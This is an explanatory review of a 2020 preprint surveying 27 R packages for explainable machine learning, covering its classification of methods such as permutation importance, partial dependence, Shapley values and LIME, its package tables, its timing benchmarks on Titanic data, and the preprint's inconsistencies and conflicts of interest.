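# "Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence": the 2020 review by Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek

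## What the review is and how it classifies explanation methods

*Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Szymon Maksymiuk, Alicja Gosiewska and Przemysław Biecek, reviews 27 software packages that help people find out how a predictive model reaches its outputs. A predictive model is a program fitted to past cases that estimates an outcome for new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. All three authors worked at the Warsaw University of Technology and wrote mainly for people who build or check such models in R, a programming language for statistics.

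R users extend the language with packages, add-on libraries that anyone can write and share. The main public repository is CRAN, the Comprehensive R Archive Network, which automatically checks submissions. Its first server launched in 1997, and it had over 100 official mirrors by 2020, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the R Package Ecosystem* (2021). All 27 reviewed packages were on CRAN.

The packages address a problem that arises because models are now easy to build. Modelling frameworks (caret and mlr3 in R, scikit-learn in Python) let an analyst train many models with very different structures and keep the one that scores best. That model is often a black box. It may predict well, but nobody can say how it arrives at its predictions. Maksymiuk and colleagues argue that analysts who work this way find problems late, and that poorly tested models soon lose their effectiveness, treat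 people unfairly or leave them with no way to appeal.

The review lists several situations in which someone needs an explanation. An analyst whose model gets certain cases wrong wants to find the cause, much as a programmer debugs code. People who receive predictions may want reasons before they trust them. A model may have picked up a previously unknown relationship in the data that the analyst would like to extract. The law can also require reasons for automated decisions, and the review cites the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, as an example. Finally, a developer who recommends a model takes on some responsibility for it, which is hard to do without understanding it. These needs can call for different explanations. Debugging requires one that is faithful to the model, but an unfaithful explanation can still win a customer's trust.

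The field has several names. A programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, popularised "explainable artificial intelligence" (XAI), and a book by Christoph Molnar did the same for "interpretable machine learning". Biecek prefers "explanatory model analysis" in the textbook he wrote with Tomasz Burzykowski. Maksymiuk and colleagues use XAI and treat the names as mostly interchangeable.

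### Publication history

The authors posted the review as a preprint on 24 September 2020 and a third version on 26 March 2021. The third version has the layout of a contributed article in *The R Journal*, but its footer still has the template's placeholders for the volume and date. By contrast, the record for *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages* (Staniak and Biecek, 2018), which the journal did publish, has dates of receipt and publication, a volume and page numbers.

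The review appears never to have been published in a journal. The University of Warsaw's faculty of mathematics, informatics and mechanics (MIMUW), where Biecek also worked, lists five items by him in *The R Journal* between 2017 and 2022, but the review is not among them, nor is it in the faculty's list of all his publications up to 2024. The MaRDI portal, a research-data catalogue, lists the review only as a preprint on its page for Przemysław Biecek. This is weak evidence by itself, because the same page also lists only a preprint for a paper on the fairmodels package that *The R Journal* published in 2022. The citation page of an R package by Maksymiuk, Biecek and Baniecki is stronger evidence, because it still gives the preprint, and authors normally cite the journal version of their work if there is one.

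Biecek announced the work in a blog post on R-bloggers, *R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*. He hoped that collecting the packages in one place would make them more visible, and he invited readers to suggest missing ones. The review describes the explanation methods in words and leaves the mathematics to textbooks. The formulas below mostly follow Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, *Explanatory Model Analysis*, and its online drafts.

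### Three groups of methods, by access to the model

Maksymiuk and colleagues classify explanation methods twice. Their first classification starts from the structure of the model.

Some models are interpretable by design. In a linear model, each variable's coefficient gives the change in the prediction when that variable rises by one unit. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no splits that a reader can follow to the end. These explanations are complete and accurate because they consist of the model's own parts, but they can still be hard to understand. A tree can have hundreds of leaves, which few people could keep in mind at once.

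Other models are too complex to read in this way, but software can still use their structure to explain them. A random forest, for instance, combines the predictions of many trees, and a program can record where each variable appears in them. For a neural network, a program can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. These methods are model-specific, meaning that each works for one class of models and needs full access to the model's internals.

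Model-agnostic methods work with any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. The software alters the input data in a controlled way, runs the model on the altered data, and compares the predictions.

The review concentrates on this last group because analysts often have to choose between models with different structures, sometimes built in different frameworks, and want to compare them by a common measure. Model-specific measures do not allow this. For example, variables can be judged by classification error in a random forest and by a statistic called information gain in boosted trees, but the two sets of numbers are not comparable, according to *Step 6. Variable-importance*, a guide from Biecek's research group.

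Maksymiuk and colleagues acknowledge that a model-agnostic explanation only approximates the model's behaviour, since it ignores the model's structure. But they also expect model-specific explanations to be rough approximations, so the two groups differ in accuracy only by degree. Gosiewska and Biecek had already argued in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) that simpler explanations are less faithful to the model, so analysts should assess the accuracy of explanations as well as that of models.

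### Six tasks, by purpose

The second classification, which organises the rest of the review, sorts methods by the purpose of the explanation. It combines two distinctions. The first is between global explanations, which cover the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and local explanations, which cover the prediction for a single case. Groups of cases fall in between, and the authors think both kinds of method usually work for them. The second distinction is between finding out which variables matter, tracing how the prediction responds to a variable, and checking how well the model performs.

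| | Global: the whole dataset | Local: one case |
|---|---|---|
| **Which variables matter?** | Model Parts: permutation importance, leave-one-covariate-out, surrogate models, aggregated Shapley values | Predict Parts: Break Down, Shapley values (SHAP), LIME |
| **How does the prediction respond to a variable?** | Model Profile: partial dependence, accumulated local effects | Predict Profile: ceteris paribus profiles, also known as ICE curves |
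| **How well does the model do?** | Model Diagnostics: residual plots, plots of a variable against predictions, demographic parity | Predict Diagnostics: local residual density plots |

The task names match functions in DALEX, a package that Biecek started, such as `model_parts`, `model_profile` and `predict_parts`, so the grid also reflects the structure of the authors' own software. This does not make the classification bad, but a package designed around other distinctions may look patchier on this grid than it would on another.

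The authors often write "dependent variables" for a model's inputs, but in ordinary statistical usage the dependent variable is the outcome, and the inputs are explanatory or independent variables.

### Model Parts: importance over a dataset

Permutation importance is, in the authors' judgement, the most popular method for this task. It rests on a simple idea: if a variable matters, scrambling it should make the predictions worse. Suppose the model $f$ makes predictions for $n$ cases, and a loss function measures how far they are from the observed outcomes. The analyst computes the loss $L$ on the original data, shuffles the values of variable $j$ among the cases while leaving everything else in place, and computes the loss again. If the new loss is $L^{*j}$, then

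$$\text{importance}_j = L^{*j} - L .$$

Some analysts use the ratio $L^{*j}/L$ instead, which ranks the variables in the same order.

An example about apartment prices in *Variable's Importance*, a draft chapter of the textbook, shows why a measure that works across models is useful. Shuffling the year of construction left a linear model's error at about 282 but raised a random forest's error from 803 to 852. So the forest makes some use of a building's age, and the linear model makes almost none. An analyst could not have learned this by comparing a coefficient with a count of tree splits.

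However, the number depends on the random shuffle, the loss function, and whether it is computed on training data or fresh data. It is advisable to repeat the shuffle and average the results. In the same chapter, averaging over ten shuffles instead of using one changed the order of two minor variables in a model of survival on the *Titanic*. According to SLDS-LMU's *Feature Importance*, part of a course at LMU Munich, the method also tends to rate correlated variables too highly.

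The other Model Parts methods include leave-one-covariate-out, which refits the model without a variable and measures the loss in performance, and surrogate models. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a small tree, that an analyst trains to imitate the complex one and then interprets in its place.

### Profiles: how the prediction responds

It is easiest to take the local version first. A ceteris paribus profile ("other things being equal") shows what the model would predict for one case if a single variable took other values. For case $i$ with inputs $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{ip}$, the profile for variable $j$ is a function of the new value $t$:

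$$h_i^{\,j}(t) = f(x_{i1}, \dots, x_{i,j-1},\, t,\, x_{i,j+1}, \dots, x_{ip}) .$$

The partial dependence profile, the most familiar method for the Model Profile task, is the average of these curves over all cases, as *Partial-dependence Profiles*, another of the textbook's chapters, explains:

$$g_j(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,j}(t) .$$

Averaging can hide opposing effects. If the prediction rises with age for half of the cases and falls by the same amount for the other half, the partial dependence profile is flat, and a reader might conclude that the model ignores age. *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus*, also from Biecek's group, notes that local behaviour may differ from global behaviour in complex models, especially for unusual cases. This is a good reason to look at both local and global explanations.

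Both kinds of profile describe the model, not the world, as Biecek and Burzykowski caution in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*. If a *Titanic* model predicts better odds of survival for a passenger when the analyst raises the fare, it does not follow that paying more would have saved anyone.

Partial dependence can also rely on combinations of values that rarely or never occur. To compute it for fare, the software gives every passenger each fare in turn, including a first-class fare for people in third class, and the model was trained on few such cases or none. Accumulated local effects avoid most of this problem by dividing the variable's range into short intervals, measuring the average change in prediction across each interval using only the cases in it, and adding up the changes. Maksymiuk and colleagues consider this method better suited to correlated variables.

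### Diagnostics: where the model goes wrong

Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge that Model Diagnostics is a very wide category with no typical method. Most of the examples involve residuals, the differences $y_i - f(x_i)$ between observed and predicted values. Plotting residuals against a variable can reveal, for example, that a model underestimates the price of every large apartment. Demographic parity instead concerns fairness, and holds when a model gives favourable predictions at the same rate to different groups, such as men and women.

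Predict Diagnostics addresses the same concern for a single case. The software finds the $k$ cases most similar to it and compares their residuals with those in the whole dataset. If the neighbours' residuals are unusually large, the prediction for this case deserves less confidence. Only one entry in the review's comparison offers a method of this kind.

### Predict Parts: dividing up one prediction

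The remaining task is to measure how much each variable contributed to a particular prediction. Break Down, introduced by Staniak and Biecek, starts from the average prediction over the dataset. It then fixes the variables one at a time at their values for the case being explained, and attributes the resulting change in the average prediction to the variable just fixed. These contributions can depend on the order in which the variables are fixed.

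Shapley values deal with this by averaging over every order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953, in game theory, to divide the gains from cooperation among players of unequal importance. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the idea to predictive models in 2010, treating the variables as players and the prediction as the gain. It spread widely after 2017, when Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published the version known as SHAP.

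Write $v(S)$ for the average prediction once the variables in the set $S$ have the values of the case in question. With $p$ variables there are $p!$ possible orders. If $B_J(j)$ is the set of variables that come before variable $j$ in order $J$, the Shapley value of $j$ is

$$\varphi_j = \frac{1}{p!} \sum_{J} \Big[ v\big(B_J(j) \cup \{j\}\big) - v\big(B_J(j)\big) \Big] .$$

In an invented example with two variables, a model predicts survival on the *Titanic*, and its average prediction is 0.30. For a woman in first class, fixing her sex alone gives 0.70, fixing her class alone gives 0.50, and fixing both gives 0.95.

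| Order | Contribution of sex | Contribution of class |
|---|---|---|
| Sex first | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 |
| Class first | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.425 | 0.225 |

The two values add up to 0.65, exactly the distance from the average prediction to hers. Shapley values always add up this way, which is one of the method's main attractions. Two others are that a variable with no effect in any combination gets zero and that interchangeable variables get equal shares. However, sex and class separately raise the prediction by 0.40 and 0.20, and a further 0.05 appears only when they occur together. The Shapley values give half of that 0.05 to each variable, so readers can't detect the interaction from 0.425 and 0.225 alone.

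The computation needed for an exact calculation grows quickly with the number of variables. Seven variables can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so software usually draws a random sample of orders. DALEX draws 25 by default, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. Faster algorithms for tree-based models use the tree structure.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a prediction without ordering the variables. It generates altered copies of the case, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple model to these predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the simple model serve as the explanation.

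Biecek and Burzykowski consider the way Shapley values handle interactions an important drawback, and their *Titanic* example illustrates the problem. For an eight-year-old boy in first class, age raises the predicted chance of survival in every ordering of the variables they sampled, and its Shapley value is about 0.25. Fare and class have values of only 0.014 and 0.025. The model uses these two variables in combination, so their contributions change sign from one ordering to another and partly cancel in the average. The small values may therefore understate how much his ticket mattered.

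## How the packages were chosen and what each can do

Maksymiuk and colleagues started from Patrick Hall's *awesome-machine-learning-interpretability*, a public list of software and reading material that Hall describes as "curated, but probably biased and incomplete". They chose it because Hall had done early work on bringing together different approaches to XAI. From its R section, they kept the packages that were on CRAN and had at least 5,000 downloads.

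They then searched CRAN itself, checking the description files of 15,993 packages on 8 July 2020 for words such as "xai", "iml" (for interpretable machine learning), "explain" and "interpretability". Many of the hits were irrelevant, such as packages that explain HTTP codes or use XAI methods to solve a separate problem. The authors removed these by hand and ended up with 27 packages.

A copy of Hall's list from 18 July 2020 gives a rough idea of how much each step contributed. It has 30 R entries, 19 of which are among the 27 packages. The eight packages missing from it are auditor, EIX, flashlight, iBreakDown, ingredients, randomForestExplainer, survxai and vivo. The keyword search may have found all eight. But Biecek co-wrote all of them except flashlight, and two of Hall's entries, DrWhyAI and modelOriented, stand for whole groups of packages by Biecek and colleagues, so some may have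 come in that way.

Both steps could miss relevant packages. A minimum number of total downloads excludes new packages, however good, and a keyword search overlooks packages described only in other terms, such as "partial dependence". It is also unclear why the review covers live but omits breakDown, which is on Hall's list and which Staniak and Biecek presented in the same article as live. The reviewers may have thought breakDown redundant next to the newer iBreakDown.

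The review also includes six Python libraries for context: aix360, eli5, interpret, lime, shap and skater. The inventors of the LIME method wrote the Python lime, and the R package of the same name is an independent implementation. Hall's list had more than 60 Python entries at the time, so six of them are too few to support a general comparison between the two languages, but they give a sense of scale. In August 2020, shap had 9,993 stars on GitHub, where users star projects to bookmark them, and DALEX, the most starred of the R packages, had 631.

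### Two packages that barely belong

The authors admit that two of the 27 packages, mcr and smbinning, may not look like XAI packages. They kept both because Hall had listed them, they met the other requirements, and dropping them arbitrarily seemed biased.

The mcr package on CRAN uses regression to compare two methods of measurement. It does not accept a model from the user, so it can't explain an existing one. Hall may have meant a different R package called mcr, which Aaron Fisher published on GitHub, in which case the review describes the wrong software. Fisher's package calculates "model class reliance", a measure of variable importance that Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) proposed in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. Hall's list was not limited to CRAN, and Fisher's package fits its subject far better.

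The smbinning package helps analysts develop scoring models, such as those lenders use to rate borrowers. Much of what it does is "binning", or dividing a variable such as income into ranges, but it also covers data exploration and variable selection. Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek did their best to extract something related to explanation from it.

smbinning also has the most downloads of all 27 packages, with 275,329 in the third version of the review. People who download it presumably want to build scorecards, but a download count doesn't show what they do with the package or how many people use it, since one person or automated system can download it many times.

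Cumulative totals also favour older packages. In the first version's figures, from August 2020, smbinning led with 190,659 downloads, followed by pdp with 133,224, while iml had 82,280. But smbinning had been on CRAN since February 2015, and iml only since March 2018. Smbinning averaged about 34,000 downloads a year, and pdp and iml about 33,000 each.

### What the packages can do

The review's central table has a column for each of the six explanation tasks, and a package gets a tick if it implements at least one method for the task. The table has 24 rows for the 27 packages. DALEX and its extension DALEXtra share a row, and ingredients and iBreakDown have none because other packages in the table import them. These are the rows for seven of the packages:

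| Package | Model Parts | Model Profile | Model Diagnostics | Predict Parts | Predict Profile | Predict Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALEX (with DALEXtra) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| iml | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| flashlight | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| modelStudio | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| fastshap | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – |
| pdp | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| lime | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – |

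In the third version's full table, nine packages measure the importance of variables both globally and for single predictions, nine offer Model Profile and nine offer Model Diagnostics. Fewer packages cover the other local tasks. Five have a tick for Predict Profile, and only the DALEX entry has one for Predict Diagnostics. The five packages that cover four or more tasks are DALEX, flashlight, iml, modelStudio and survxai. The survxai package explains survival models, which estimate the time until an event such as death or equipment failure.

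Some of the ticks do not fit the review's definitions. Its standard example of a Predict Profile method is the ICE curve, for which it cites a 2015 article by Alex Goldstein and colleagues. It cites the same article for ICEbox, a package mainly for drawing ICE curves, yet ICEbox has no tick for Predict Profile. The pdp package also lacks this tick, although the review's appendix describes it as a tool for computing partial dependence and ICE.

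The iml package gets the tick for Predict Profile even though, like both of these packages, it usually draws curves for a whole dataset at once. That is closer to a global explanation, but it doesn't justify leaving out only the other two. Coding them the same way as iml would raise the count for Predict Profile from five to seven, and local profiles would look much less neglected.

There is a smaller discrepancy with survxai. The authors timed a Model Profile function in it but gave it no tick for that task.

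The first version also has a tick for ICEbox under Predict Parts, although an ICE curve does not divide a prediction among variables. It has one for the live package under Predict Profile, although the authors describe live as similar to LIME, their example of a Predict Parts method. Between the first version and the third, the number of Predict Profile ticks fell from six to five and the number for Model Diagnostics rose from eight to nine.

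The first version's text does not match its table either. According to the text, eleven packages offered global profiles and ten offered diagnostics, but the table had nine and eight ticks, and counting DALEX and DALEXtra separately adds only one to each. Errors of this size hardly affect the broad pattern, but they matter to anyone relying on a particular cell or on a difference of one or two packages between columns.

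Even a correct tick shows only that a package has at least one method of that type. The vip package extracts importance measures built into several classes of model and adds three model-agnostic ones, based on permutation, Shapley values and variance. The forestmodel package plots the coefficients of linear models and a few similar kinds. Both get one tick for Model Parts. The iml package implements LIME and Shapley values, while lime implements only LIME, but each gets one tick for Predict Parts. The table doesn't show whether a method is accurate, well documented or easy to use, and a specialised package may do its one job better than a broad one.

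### Which modelling frameworks they work with

A model-agnostic method can in principle explain any model, but the software still needs the model's predictions, which can be awkward to get. For example, several frameworks offer random forests, and although the algorithm should be the same in each, the parameter names and prediction commands differ.

The authors therefore checked the packages against seven frameworks. Four are written in R (mlr, mlr3, parsnip and caret) and two in Python (keras and scikit-learn), while h2o is written in Java and has official versions for both languages. They distinguished three levels of support:

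- With full support, the user only has to provide the model, or at most load another library.
- With partial support, the user must also write a function that extracts the predictions. For flashlight, this function takes a model and some new data and returns a list of predictions.
- The lowest level takes more work, such as setting up a connection between R and Python by hand.

Among the R packages, twelve fully support caret, ten parsnip, four mlr and three h2o, while mlr3, keras and scikit-learn have two each. Only DALEXtra and modelStudio fully support all seven frameworks. The authors call caret the best supported framework and mlr3 the worst, and they suspect that age explains the difference, since mlr3 was new. On the R packages alone, mlr3 ties with keras and scikit-learn, but it falls behind both when Python libraries are included.

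The comparison excludes five packages. EIX, forestmodel, randomForestExplainer and smbinning work only with particular kinds of model, and mcr fits its own. Ten others, including flashlight, pdp and fastshap, have no full support for any framework. Partial support requires the user to write a function, but this is often a single line of R, and an analyst who can train a model in caret can usually write it.

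Full support can take more effort than the definition suggests. For example, ModelOriented, the group that publishes the DrWhy.AI packages, gives instructions for explaining a scikit-learn model with DALEXtra. The user needs Anaconda, a distribution of Python, and must save the model to a file and supply the data separately, because the Python object does not store the data. The user may also have to specify which Python environment to use. After that, one command prepares the model for explanation.

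The marks for modelStudio also seem inconsistent. In his blog post *XAI in the jungle of competing frameworks for machine learning*, Biecek explains that DALEX puts a "wrapper" around a model, a standard interface through which other software can get predictions and residuals. DALEXtra has ready-made wrappers for several more frameworks. Once a model has a wrapper, modelStudio, auditor, ingredients, iBreakDown and vivo can all explain it, whichever framework it came from. ModelOriented's instructions apply three of these packages to a scikit-learn model. Yet in the review's table, modelStudio has a tick for full scikit-learn support, while the other four have the lowest level. If help from DALEXtra counts, all five should have the tick, and if it doesn't, modelStudio should probably lose it.

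### Comparing models and the Rashomon effect

Biecek's post also explains why his group cared so much about frameworks. They were working with a company whose model consisted of if-else rules in Salesforce, a business software platform. Part of the team wanted to build competing models in mlr and part in scikit-learn, and Biecek planned to add h2o as a benchmark, so they needed a way to compare models from four different systems.

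Maksymiuk and colleagues connect such comparisons with the Rashomon effect, in which observers give contradictory accounts of the same event. The effect is named after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, and the statistician Leo Breiman brought the idea into machine learning in 2001. The review uses the term for different models representing the same relationship differently. Its example is a linear model that misses a curved relationship which a random forest captures.

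The linear model in this example may simply be worse. The harder case is when the models predict equally well. Smith, Mansilla and Goulding (2020), in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*, use the term "Rashomon set" for alternative models that perform as well as a reference model but have different functional forms. They point out that analysing just one of these models does not guarantee any insight into the process that generated the data.

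Model class reliance, the measure that Fisher's mcr package calculates, is a direct response to this problem. Suppose the analyst chooses a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear models with certain inputs, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$, and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the reference:

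$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon \,\} .$$

The model class reliance for variable $j$ is the range of its importance over this set:

$$\Big[\ \min_{f \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon} \text{importance}_j(f),\ \ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon} \text{importance}_j(f)\ \Big] .$$

Suppose a lender's model relies heavily on income, but another model ignores income and predicts repayment just as well from occupation. The range of reliance on income across good models then starts at zero, so the lender can't conclude that income is indispensable. If the range starts well above zero, every good model in the class relies on income.

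Maksymiuk and colleagues name eight packages designed to show explanations of two or more models in a single chart: auditor, DALEX, DALEXtra, flashlight, ingredients, modelDown, modelStudio and vivo. These packages compare only models the analyst has already trained. Even if a variable is important in three such models, there may be a fourth, equally accurate model that doesn't use it.

These comparisons are still useful. DALEXtra has a "funnel plot" that divides a dataset by the values of each variable and compares two models' errors within each part. In ModelOriented's example, a linear model and a random forest predict apartment prices with similar overall error, but the plot shows that the linear model is better for cheap and expensive apartments and the forest for mid-priced ones. An analyst could use this to choose between the models or combine them.

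The list of eight has inconsistencies. According to the review's appendix, shapper can plot explanations for several models together and survxai also provides comparisons, but neither is on the list. It is also unclear why modelStudio is on the list, because the first version of the review described showing several models at once as a feature that arenar, a newer package by Biecek's group, added to what modelStudio offered.

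### The authors' own packages

According to the review's bibliography, Biecek co-wrote 13 of the 27 packages, including all of the eight for comparing models except flashlight. His co-authors also worked on some of the packages. For example, Maksymiuk maintains DALEXtra, and Gosiewska co-wrote auditor and survxai. This is a conflict of interest, since the three were comparing their own software with its competitors.

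The review would have misrepresented the field if it had left out the many XAI packages that Biecek's group had published for R. The authors took their initial list from an outsider and set a minimum number of downloads that excluded several of their own newer packages, such as triplot and fairmodels. Because they merged or left out some rows in the capability table, Biecek's packages take up 10 of 24 rows instead of 13 of 27. Some of the coding errors also put these packages at a disadvantage, such as the omission of shapper and survxai from the comparison list. It doesn't look as if anyone adjusted the ticks in the table to favour these packages.

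The choice of criteria is a bigger concern than the ticks. The family consists of many small packages around a shared core, so it does well on any count of packages, whereas iml puts a comparable range of methods into one package. The shared core also affects the results for frameworks. DALEX, auditor, ingredients, iBreakDown and vivo have identical rows in the compatibility table, as expected of packages that use the same wrapper. Eight of the twelve packages that fully support at least one framework are Biecek's, but these eight results are not independent.

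Comparing models was an early design goal of the family. In *DALEX* (2018), the article that introduced the package, Biecek wrote that every explainer in it works for one model or a collection of models. So the family naturally does better than other packages when the review uses side-by-side charts as a criterion two years later. It also does better on coverage of the six tasks, which correspond to DALEX's own functions. Both criteria are reasonable, particularly for analysts who choose between models from several frameworks, but they matter less to someone who wants a partial dependence plot of a single caret model.

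The four most downloaded packages in August 2020 were smbinning, pdp, lime and iml, none of them by Biecek. DALEX came fifth. Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek praise flashlight for letting users give some cases more weight than others when computing explanations, which distinguishes it from DALEX and iml. Weights are important in survey data, where one respondent may represent many people, but neither the capability table nor the compatibility table has a column for them.

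## What happened when the packages were run on the same data

Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek also wrote a short document of example code for each package and timed the code on an ordinary work laptop. Their timing table covers all 27 packages except forestmodel.

The examples all use a dataset from DALEX that describes the 2,207 people aboard the *Titanic*. Models estimate each person's chance of survival from seven variables: gender, age, class, port of embarkation, fare, and two counts of relatives aboard. According to R Documentation's *Passengers and Crew on the RMS Titanic Data*, 1,317 were passengers. The other 890 were crew, whose fare the dataset records as zero.

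### The wider timings

The authors timed each block of code separately, then reported the median for each explanation task and the total for each package. These are some of their figures, in seconds:

| Package | Task | Median time | Total for all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| pdp | Model Profile | 0.06 | 0.45 (4 examples) |
| lime | Predict Parts | 0.40 | 0.80 (2) |
| vip | Model Parts | 1.69 | 310.58 (5) |
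| DALEX | Model Parts | 6.01 | 36.18 (18) |
| iml | Model Parts | 42.30 | 115.02 (9) |
| fastshap | Predict Parts | 107.93 | 430.09 (4) |
| modelStudio | Full report | 183.09 | 183.09 (1) |
| randomForestExplainer | Full report | 478.80 | 1,027.16 (7) |

The slowest packages generate reports. modelStudio took about three minutes and randomForestExplainer about eight, but each produces a complete document that people can read later without further computation, so it would be unfair to compare their times with that of a package that draws one curve.

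The medians can also mislead. The vip package looks fast by its median, but its five examples took more than five minutes in total, so at least one ran for over a minute. The Model Parts figure for iml probably includes measures of interaction between variables, which appear in the iml example code from MI2DataLab, the authors' research group. In a separate test, iml took less than nine seconds to compute permutation importance alone.

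The fastshap examples were surprisingly slow given the package's name, taking 107.92, 106.30 and 107.93 seconds for three different tasks. Times this close suggest that each example ran the same large calculation, perhaps Shapley values for everyone in the dataset, and then displayed a different part of the result.

### DALEX, flashlight and iml on one random forest

The more informative test is a comparison of the three packages that the authors recommend to beginners. They trained one random forest on the *Titanic* data, explained it with each package, and tried to keep the settings the same. The times are again in seconds:

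| Method | DALEX | flashlight | iml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4.59 | 5.64 | 8.86 |
| Shapley values | 10.23 | 7.11 | 0.33 |
| Ceteris paribus profile | 0.05 | 0.03 | 10.02 |
| Partial dependence profile | 2.99 | 3.18 | 11.28 |

No package is fastest throughout, and the largest gaps arise because the packages do different amounts of work.

For Shapley values, all three used 50 random orderings of the variables. For each variable in an ordering, DALEX and flashlight average the model's predictions over a sample of people, here 50. With seven variables, that requires roughly

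$$50 \text{ orderings} \times 7 \text{ variables} \times 50 \text{ people} = 17{,}500 \text{ predictions.}$$

In each ordering, iml uses a single person from the data for each variable, and compares the prediction before and after the variable changes:

$$50 \text{ orderings} \times 7 \text{ variables} \times 2 = 700 \text{ predictions.}$$

DALEX and flashlight need about 25 times as many predictions and took 31 and 22 times as long, so the number of predictions accounts for most of the gap. Maksymiuk and colleagues add that the two slower packages store results from individual orderings, which lets them show how much the contributions vary. The DALEX code also leaves the outcome in the data as an eighth column, so the package may have done some unnecessary work on a variable the model doesn't use.

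The extra predictions make the DALEX and flashlight results more stable for the same number of orderings. An analyst could make iml's results more stable by requesting more orderings. With 1,250, iml would also make 17,500 predictions and, at the same speed, take about eight seconds. It therefore appears faster mainly because its calculation is rougher, although the authors found the three sets of results very similar. For tree-based models, they name another package, treeshap, as the fastest in R.

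The gap for ceteris paribus profiles arises because iml computes a curve for all 2,207 people, while DALEX and flashlight compute only the one the user wants. To get a single curve from iml, the user has to give it a dataset containing only that person. Since a partial dependence profile is the average of everyone's curves, iml does almost the same work for both methods, and its two times are close.

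For partial dependence, Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek limited DALEX and flashlight to 1,000 people, but iml had no such setting. With 101 values of fare, DALEX and flashlight each made 101,000 predictions and iml made 222,907. iml made 2.2 times as many predictions but took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long, so the extra predictions explain a little over half of the gap in running time, at least on a logarithmic scale.

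### Different scales for importance

In the permutation importance test, the code for DALEX and flashlight measures performance with the AUC, while the code for iml uses log loss. This mismatch affects the results as well as the times. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen victim, so it depends only on how the model ranks people. Log loss depends on the predicted probabilities themselves and heavily penalises confident mistakes.

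The iml package also reports importance as a ratio by default, according to RDocumentation's *FeatureImp*. In MI2DataLab's example, shuffling gender raises the log loss from about 0.38 to 0.63, so gender gets an importance of 1.67. A change in AUC can't be that large, because AUC only runs from 0 to 1. Readers can compare the order of the variables across the three charts, with some caution, but not the lengths of the bars. Using the same loss function in all three packages could have avoided this, since each accepts one supplied by the user.

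### What the timings leave out

Maksymiuk and colleagues warn that their benchmark "should not be considered the final comparison of the speed of the packages". They offer it as a way to develop an intuition, and point out that the example code often relies on default settings that differ between packages.

The review's timings show how much settings matter. DALEX took 10.23 seconds to compute Shapley values in the three-way test, but 41.08 seconds for a chart in the appendix. MI2DataLab's example code for DALEX uses 50 orderings and doesn't limit the number of people to average over, which may explain the longer time. But the timing table gives only 36.18 seconds for all 18 DALEX examples, including that one, so either the settings or the laptop's speed changed between runs.

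The dataset is also small, and the authors expect some explanations to become very slow or impossible on large ones. The ranking of packages could change too. With 100 times as many people, iml would need about 22 million predictions for the same partial dependence profile, while DALEX and flashlight, still limited to 1,000 people, would need no more than before.

Most importantly, a timing benchmark doesn't test whether an explanation is right. For example, MI2DataLab's code for flashlight draws partial dependence profiles for a random forest and a decision tree on the same chart, but mistakenly takes the second column of the forest's predictions and the first column of the tree's. The chart therefore shows the chance of survival for one model and the chance of death for the other. A reader could easily conclude that two models which broadly agree have learned opposite relationships. The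 code runs normally, and its running time doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Measuring the quality of explanations

Other researchers have tried to measure quality directly. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, a 2023 survey by Le, Nauta and colleagues, covers 17 toolkits for evaluating explanations, with 86 metrics between them. Only one of these toolkits, the Python library aix360, is also in the R review.

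They compared the metrics with twelve criteria for a good explanation. Many metrics tested whether explanations were faithful to the model, stable under small changes to the input, and plausible to people. Five criteria had no metric, including whether an explanation meets its users' needs and whether it conveys its uncertainty. No toolkit covered more than six of the twelve criteria.

Le and colleagues also checked whether different toolkits give the same answer for the same metric. They chose "infidelity", which tests whether an explanation correctly predicts how the model's output will respond to a change in the input. If $\Phi$ is the list of scores that the explanation gives to the inputs, and $I$ is a random change to those inputs, then

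$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big] .$$

The first term is the change in output that the explanation implies, and the second is the actual change. A perfect score is zero.

Le and colleagues applied the metric to three explanations of how a model classified a single image of a handwritten digit. For Saliency, an older method, the metric's original code gave 10.02, while the toolkits InterpretDL, Captum and Quantus gave 13.81, 7,423 and 5,356,752. The toolkits change the input in different ways by default, which is enough to produce these differences. All four implementations ranked the three explanation methods in the same order, but one image is too little evidence to rely on that. Le and colleagues advise against comparing scores from different toolkits but consider comparisons within one toolkit useful.

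One response is to standardise the whole procedure. *ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) presents a Python framework that runs SHAP, LIME and DiCE through a common interface. DiCE looks for small changes to a case that would reverse the model's decision. The framework includes three datasets on subjects where fairness matters: criminal reoffending, income and lending. Its metrics cover fidelity to the model, the number of variables in an explanation, and stability when the input changes slightly.

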